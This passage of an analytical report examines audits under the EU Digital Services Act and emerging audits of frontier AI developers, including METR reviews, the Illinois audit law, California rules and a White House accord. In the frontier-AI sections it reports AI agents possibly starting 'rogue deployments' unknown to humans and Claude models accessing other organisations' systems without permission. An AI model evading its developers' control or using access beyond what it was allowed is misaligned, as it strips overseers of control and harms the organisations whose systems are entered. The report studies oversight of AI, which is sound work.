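The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% suggests that platforms improved, but the two rounds are not directly comparable. The second round added four services. The percentages also exclude cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, so a negative conclusion that is replaced by a refusal to conclude drops out of the count. Auditors did not become more lenient everywhere. Negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people who reported illegal content what the platform had decided. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from no negative conclusions to the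 highest share of any service.

Zornetta's study of the first 19 audit reports shows that auditors found material inaccuracies in nearly all the platforms' transparency reports. This is evidence for compulsory audits, because outsiders had long suspected such errors but could not check the figures. The auditors mostly used substantive tests, such as checking samples of content decisions, rather than testing the platforms' controls. Few systematically compared a platform's transparency report with the decisions it had sent to the Commission's public database, though this check takes fairly little effort and needs only records the platform has already disclosed.

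### Duties without benchmarks

Reasonable assurance requires suitable criteria, which the Act often does not supply. For example, platforms must act "promptly", explain themselves in plain language and take "reasonable" measures against systemic risks. Someone has to turn these requirements into testable criteria before an auditor can assess compliance.

In the first round of DSA audits, the platform often defined the legal terms it was audited against. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), based on a reading of most of the reports, found that EY audited Facebook against the text of the law and management's own definitions where there were any. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as at least seven infringements in a year, after which it would block the user's account or content locally for 24 hours.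 EY's contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation. An auditor working this way can check whether Facebook handled complaints within 72 hours, but not whether 72 hours satisfies the law.

Holznagel argues that this fails the auditor's basic task of assessing compliance with the Act. The auditors have a partial defence, because the delegated regulation tells them to take the company's benchmarks into account when they define the criteria, and accountants who decide for themselves what a law means may get it wrong. Holznagel accepts that auditors would disagree more if they interpreted the law themselves, but sees competing readings as a step towards an agreed standard. Publishing the definitions also has some value, since a regulator or a campaign group can now argue that seven infringements are too many.

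*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors tested the same three duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty forbids advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. At Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted the user's stated age as the basis for that knowledge. At YouTube, EY reported that it had validated the system that separates minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure. Relying on stated age misses any child who enters a false birth date, and readers cannot tell how often YouTube's system would miss one.

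The auditors also treated the recommendation feeds differently. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing a user's settings. At TikTok, KPMG said it could not assess every change to the system, so it lacked the evidence to determine whether the settings had worked throughout the audit period. KPMG reached a negative conclusion, unlike the other auditors, whose conclusions were positive.

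Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admit the limits of their tests reach negative conclusions, while those who make unsupported claims reach positive ones. Four reports are weak evidence for such a serious fault. KPMG audited only TikTok in this sample, so the difference may reflect one firm's caution. The researchers also had only the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may describe tests that those versions omit.

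They propose that auditors create simulated users, such as an account that behaves like a 14-year-old's, and record which advertisements and videos it receives. Like the audit studies of hiring, this would test the platform's behavior instead of its documentation, and the auditors could repeat it during the year.

### Audits of systemic risk

The duties on systemic risk are the vaguest. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked only procedure. They looked at whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a mitigation measure. When they recommended changes, they usually asked for clearer policies or better records.

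A platform must assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal rules for identifying such features. To go further and name a feature that the platform should have assessed, an auditor would have had to decide what counts as critical.

In its report on YouTube, EY stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. Yet the recommendation algorithm is probably the main way a video platform could create the risks in question. The audits can therefore confirm that YouTube has a process for thinking about its algorithm, but not whether the algorithm is harmful.

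By the second round most platforms had a general framework for managing risk, but the auditors remained unsure. In KPMG's count of conclusions on the duty to reduce systemic risks, 30% were positive, 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative. The auditors reached no conclusion in the remaining 17% or so. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), which proposes decision trees for assessing effects on fundamental rights, says that methods for assessing systemic risk are still missing.

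There has been more progress on child protection. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines under which self-declared age is not enough, and services with high-risk content should verify users' ages. The guidelines are not binding, but auditors can compare platforms against them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies measured themselves against these guidelines in the third round, which began to appear in late 2026. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that users would move to less safe sites and that checks would endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and judged Pornhub non-compliant for the second year in a row.

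### When the regulator is already investigating

Auditors often gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, where a second opinion would have been most useful. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 such provisions at Facebook and KPMG gave none on six at TikTok, reasoning that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach.

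Holznagel considers it unlawful, noting that EY itself reported that Facebook had cooperated fully and had not restricted EY's work. The auditors' caution is understandable, since a regulator's contrary finding could expose them to legal claims. But someone else may always hold evidence that an auditor lacks. If the equality regulator were investigating the hypothetical employer, the employer's auditor could still count how many applications the recruiters had opened and state that the conclusion rested only on that evidence.

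FTI issued conclusions on X's systemic-risk duties during an open investigation, showing that an auditor could do so. Two of the conclusions were negative. X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and the unsettled law. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO, which belongs to the same industry group as the large accounting firms, gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 companies that had published two rounds of audits by then, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

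X broke no rule by switching auditors, and Albert notes that other EU audit laws require companies to rotate them. X's motive is unproven, but the sequence is what one would expect from the Gujarat experiment when the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. BDO's report also shows that the totals can be misleading. KPMG found that X received no negative conclusion on any individual duty in the second round, so the change of auditor may account for part of the apparent improvement.

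### Whether regulators agreed with the auditors

There are few cases to compare. By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations as a result, according to KPMG, but it had imposed only one fine, on X.

In that case the Commission and the auditor disagreed about at least one duty. FTI reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that X gave researchers the required access to its public data. The Commission had reached the opposite view in its preliminary findings, as Zornetta recounts, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included failing to give researchers access. FTI was the strictest auditor of the first round on systemic risk but, by the Commission's reading, too lenient on data access. A researcher's attempt to obtain the data would have been a better test, because a review of internal processes is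 weak evidence of access.

In other cases, the regulator found problems where the auditors had reached no conclusion. AliExpress's first auditor gave no conclusion on the company's main systemic-risk duties, and the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million in connection with the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. TikTok's first auditor also gave no conclusion on these duties. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) listed a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Act. The finding concerns TikTok's "For You" feed, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). TikTok can still contest it before any final decision.

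These cases don't show how often the audits are wrong, because the Commission investigates platforms it already suspects. Nobody has checked a random sample of the positive conclusions the way the researchers in Gujarat checked pollution readings.

### A fixed ratio and a broad judgement

The two laws have almost opposite designs.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is covered | In practice, each employer | The Commission, in a public list |
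| What the auditor must report | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | A conclusion on every applicable duty |
| Criteria | A formula, with no pass mark | Legal duties, many without a benchmark |
| Duty after a bad result | Publish it | Publish it, then act on the recommendations or explain why not |
| Highest penalty | $1,500 for each violation | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Typical weakness | No report, for reasons outsiders cannot determine | A report that adopts the company's definitions or gives no conclusion |

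Anyone who has the four numbers in the hiring example can calculate the ratio of 0.73, and two competent auditors with the same data should agree on it. This makes it hard for an employer to get a more favorable result from the same figures by changing auditors. The employer has more discretion beforehand, when it decides whether the law applies, which months to include and whether its tool selects people or only scores them, and recalculating the ratio doesn't check any of those decisions.

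An auditor under the EU law can ask far more important questions, including whether a platform harms children. But FTI and BDO judged the same duties at the same company quite differently, and most readers cannot tell which auditor was right. A fixed test would help with some of these duties. The Commission could require every auditor to send the platform a set number of reports of illegal content and publish how long it took to answer. Auditors would then use their own judgement only for what such tests cannot measure.

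New York could learn from how the EU identifies which companies must be audited. The online marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit report by December 2025, and KPMG could name both because the Commission had designated them as platforms subject to audit. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission has since issued preliminary findings against Temu over its checks on unsafe products. If New York employers had to register every hiring tool they use, including those they consider exempt, the city agency could ask them to justify the exemption for any tool without an audit report.

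## Audits of frontier AI developers: laws, voluntary agreements and first practice

Google and Meta pay for yearly audits of their online platforms under the Digital Services Act, but those audits do not cover how they develop and control their most capable AI models. No American law yet requires a frontier developer, a company that trains such models, to have an outsider audit its safety work. Illinois will be the first state to require such audits, from 2028. Until then, assessors depend on what developers agree to show them.

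### Reviews under agreed terms

Several organisations examine frontier models by agreement with the developers. METR, an American non-profit, measures what AI agents can do and assesses whether companies can control them. Apollo Research, in London, tests models for deceptive behaviour, and AISI tests them for the British government. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

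Most of this work is technical testing. Twice in 2026, METR came closer to an audit by also examining companies' claims and safeguards.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or less capable Anthropic models automating research and development. METR reviewed this argument using non-public material that Anthropic provided for the review and non-public information from an earlier one. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

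The risk could still be very low, because METR's finding concerns the argument for the claim. The company makes a claim and an outsider checks it, which accountants would call attestation. However, there is no accepted standard for how much evidence such a claim needs, so another competent reviewer might have accepted the argument.

METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* on its own website, in an original and an updated version. METR recommends the original, which covers the risk report as METR first received it. An appendix explains how the review worked and how the two versions differ, so readers can see what changed. They could not do this if METR and Anthropic had settled the wording in private.

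Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR tested the most capable models inside the companies and could read their chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information on how they used, monitored and controlled these models.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that AI agents at the four companies could have started a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates without any human knowing, and that they had a motive to do so. This is a weaker claim than saying that any of them had done it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

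The companies kept some control over publication. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve non-public evidence for publication. METR thanked the four companies for more direct access and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had previously had. But readers may be unable to check an assessor's conclusions if the assessor needs permission to cite the evidence, even if it is free to conclude anything.

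METR also depends on developers for access to their models and for tokens, the units in which developers measure use. It discloses that several companies have provided both, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An assessor that needs continued access has a reason to stay on good terms with a company even if the company pays it no fee.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

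Assessors also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

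The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff send to outsiders, and the public statements do not show whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. But the dispute may make employees elsewhere more cautious. An auditor could reduce this problem by agreeing with the company in writing, before the work starts, which employees may speak to the auditor, about what, and through which channels.

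### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It had passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to five, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), explains that California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large AI developers, but neither requires a yearly independent audit.

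The audit duty applies only to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. The developer and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The Act would not help a job applicant rejected by a screening tool, even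 if the tool ran on a frontier model.

From 2028, each large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using models internally. Because developers write their own frameworks, two developers could pass the audit with very different thresholds for danger. The Act itself sets one important criterion by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

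The Act requires the auditor to check compliance only with Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, public reports and the audit itself. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15. An auditor would therefore look at the developer's procedure for handling incidents, which belongs in the framework, but would not have to check whether the reports arrived on time. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

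| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Demonstrated ability, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety | Who decides whether an auditor qualifies |
| Independence | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and payment does not depend on the result | Consultancy work, length of appointment, later jobs with the developer |
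| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | Whether the auditor may interview staff |
| Conclusion | Whether the developer has "substantially complied", with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations | Reasonable or limited assurance |
| Internal controls | A detailed assessment, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the rules | What counts as an adequate control |
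| Other contents | The people involved, conflicts of interest, methods, types of information reviewed, lead auditor's signature | How much detail to give |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receipt | When the auditor must finish |
| Retention | The unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years | |

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The framework duty also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that week would have a new framework to examine but almost no record of the developer following it. Some older evidence should exist because developers already publish similar frameworks under California's law. However, a full-year test of controls could not finish before 2029.

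### Who sees the Illinois report

The developer decides what to redact. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit.

The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general also receive the redacted version, and the Act allows redactions even when they ask for access. The auditor is therefore the only party outside the company certain to see the full report. The legislators evidently expected officials to obtain an unredacted copy sometimes, because another clause exempts such copies in the state's possession from freedom of information requests.

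Only the attorney general can sue over violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue, while the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6%. A developer violates the law if it fails to have an audit or doesn't follow its own framework. A critical audit report could become evidence against the company that paid for it, which gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks and choose lenient auditors.

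Outsiders will find it easier to check compliance with the Illinois law than with New York City's hiring law. From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement, and the agency must publish a list of those that have filed. Outsiders can then check whether each company on the list has published an audit report. A developer could still stay off the list by not filing, with a penalty of $1,000 a day, but training costs and revenue on this scale are harder to hide than a recruiter's use of software.

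The same section requires large developers to share the agency's administrative costs. Illinois could also have paid auditors from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, but under the Act each developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

The Act forbids retaliation against staff responsible for addressing the risk of serious incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This list does not include the outside auditor, so an employee who told the auditor more than the company wanted might have to rely on other laws for protection.

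### Auditing standards without AI criteria

The Illinois auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Act does not define this phrase or name any standard. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules accountants follow when auditing financial statements. The accounting profession there has separate standards for attestation on other subjects, which would suit an audit of safety controls better.

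An auditor could still use general auditing standards to check whether a developer finished its risk assessment before releasing a model, or whether the manager who approved the release had the authority to stop it.

They do not settle how many tests would show that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon, or how reliable a safeguard must be. Suppose a developer's framework requires a risk report before each release. A compliance auditor finds a complete report with the right signatures and concludes that the developer has complied. A technical reviewer reads the same report and finds, as METR did with Anthropic's, that the evidence does not support the conclusion. Both could be right, but the technical reviewer's finding is the one readers most need.

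The ban on misleading statements might bring the two approaches together. If a developer publicly calls a risk very low but has only weak evidence, the auditor has to consider whether the statement was materially misleading and, if so, whether it was reasonable and made in good faith. That requires technical judgement, and reputable experts may disagree.

A developer's security rules could make it hard for an auditor to document the audit adequately. To protect secrets, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. But ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, requires auditors to keep enough documentation for another experienced practitioner to understand what they did and why. One solution would be for the auditor to keep full working papers in a locked room at the developer's office, provided the developer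 could not alter them.

### California's rules for auditors

California has started by regulating AI auditors. According to the legislature's digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out audits covered by the law. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, and anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website.

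Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with an auditee during its audit. They must also refuse an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence or objectivity. This requirement is broader than the Illinois rule on financial interests, since it could cover a firm that had just advised the developer on its safety controls. It also covers more kinds of relationship than an earlier version of the bill, which barred auditors from working for an auditee in the 12 months before or after the audit, but it is more open to dispute than that simpler test.

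Accountants licensed in California who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, because the state's Board of Accountancy already regulates them. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the new law, it must notify the board, which must investigate. The agency can remove auditors from the register and refer cases to the attorney general. These rules do not require anyone to be audited, and registration does not in itself show that an auditor understands frontier models.

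The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), concerns "independent verification organisations". The state designates them for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and identifying suitable measurements and methods for doing so. The agency must act on their selection and regulation by 1 January 2028, and consult working groups on standards, procedures and criteria. Designated organisations will report to the agency and the legislature each year.

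Under an early version of SB 813, if someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The digest of the final version contains no such presumption.

The working groups could eventually produce some of the technical criteria that Illinois lacks. However, California's deadline for acting on verification organisations falls on the day the Illinois audits begin, and its register may come a year later, so the first Illinois auditors will probably have to choose many of their own methods.

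### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments. In four cases, Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

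The accord has four layers:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

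Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers includes a public report, and the accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

The accord itself had no deadlines, but on 3 December officials and the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed on some. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are then to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges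 remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Under these dates, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit against, whereas an accountant working under ISAE 3000 must establish that suitable criteria exist before accepting a job. The auditor could spend January planning, but if the company asks the auditor to help write the standards, the auditor will later be reviewing its own work.

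Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if the rules favoured accredited firms. The objection is still sound, because a company could currently satisfy the accord with a two-week review of one control by a firm that helped design that control.

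### The European code and proposals in Congress

The EU AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show compliance by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety and security chapter requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. The two main exceptions are for a model that is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, and for a company that cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days.

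The second exception may matter while few organisations have the necessary skills. The code also asks for model evaluations, which are narrower than an audit of whether a company follows its safety procedures. An external evaluator might find that a model gives dangerous answers without learning that a manager had seen the same result and ignored it.

Secure AI Now, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, wants the U.S. Congress to make third-party evaluation mandatory. Its *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's report on the four companies as evidence. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

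OpenAI also favours a federal framework. It argues that the federal government has capabilities no private company can match, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in cybersecurity and in biological and nuclear defence. This is a good argument for having government specialists do some of the testing, since a private auditor may not know which model answers would help a weapon-maker. It is a weaker argument that private auditors are unnecessary, because they can check approvals and interview managers without classified intelligence. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because any such law would cover it.

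Illinois can let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules if the federal one requires independent audits and incident reporting that are at least as strict. The White House accord seems unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary and describes the audit only briefly.

### Arguments over compulsory audits

Supporters of the Illinois law argue that developers should not be the only judges of their own safety work. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, quoted by the blog anintent, objected that AI companies now "grade their own homework". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

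METR's work gives this argument some support. Its reviewers were unconvinced by an argument that Anthropic had found convincing enough to publish. In the four-company assessment, METR reached conclusions about internal models that outsiders could not have tested. The companies in both examples volunteered, so the examples do not show what an auditor would find at a company that had refused. Supporters can reply that this is a reason to make audits compulsory.

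NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected that no recognised standards exist for such audits. Its members have an obvious interest in avoiding the cost, but the objection is correct. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires. The deadline may well speed up that work, because few firms will invest in a service that nobody has to buy. It may also produce hurried methods that later auditors find hard to abandon.

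The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. Companies could face different requirements in each state, and Levi and colleagues call the existing laws a patchwork. Their law firm, Skadden, which sells advice on such compliance problems, suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the first compulsory one. That seems sensible for a developer with no experience of audits. The public would benefit less, since the developer could fix the problems the trial revealed or just learn what to hide from the auditor.

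An auditor who sees unreleased models and security plans becomes a target for thieves, so developers can reasonably insist on strict confidentiality precautions. The same precautions can also hide unflattering evidence. An independent person with access to the full report could check whether each redaction protects a real secret, but the Illinois law does not provide for one.

Yearly audits may also be too slow. METR's review of Anthropic's February report appeared in May and covered models no more capable than Opus 4.6. Two months later, AISI was testing the newer Mythos 5, which the review did not cover. An audit of the company's procedures should stay valid longer than a judgement about one model, if the company follows those procedures for each new release. Some assurance firms have started to retest agents more often. Desai describes a new service, from an American accountants' institute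 and the certification company AIUC, that combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests.

### What assessors have completed

| Arrangement | Main duty or promise | Date | Completed work by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 assessments | Voluntary review of risks and safeguards | Spring 2026 | Two published assessments, neither an audit against a fixed standard |
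| White House accord | Hire an external auditor | By 31 December 2026 | No completed audit announced |
| Illinois law | Yearly compliance audit | From 2028 | None |
| California SB 813 | Act on designating verification organisations | By 1 January 2028 | None; does not require audits |
| California AB 1405 | Register auditors | From 1 January 2029 | None; does not require audits |

METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026. A second round would show whether the companies had acted on the first round's findings, and whether they were still willing to give as much access to an assessor that had published unwelcome conclusions.

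OpenAI may face a compulsory audit in Europe before the one in Illinois. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a large search engine in August 2026, so OpenAI has to hire an auditor under the Digital Services Act. The auditor will check whether OpenAI meets its duties as the operator of an online service.
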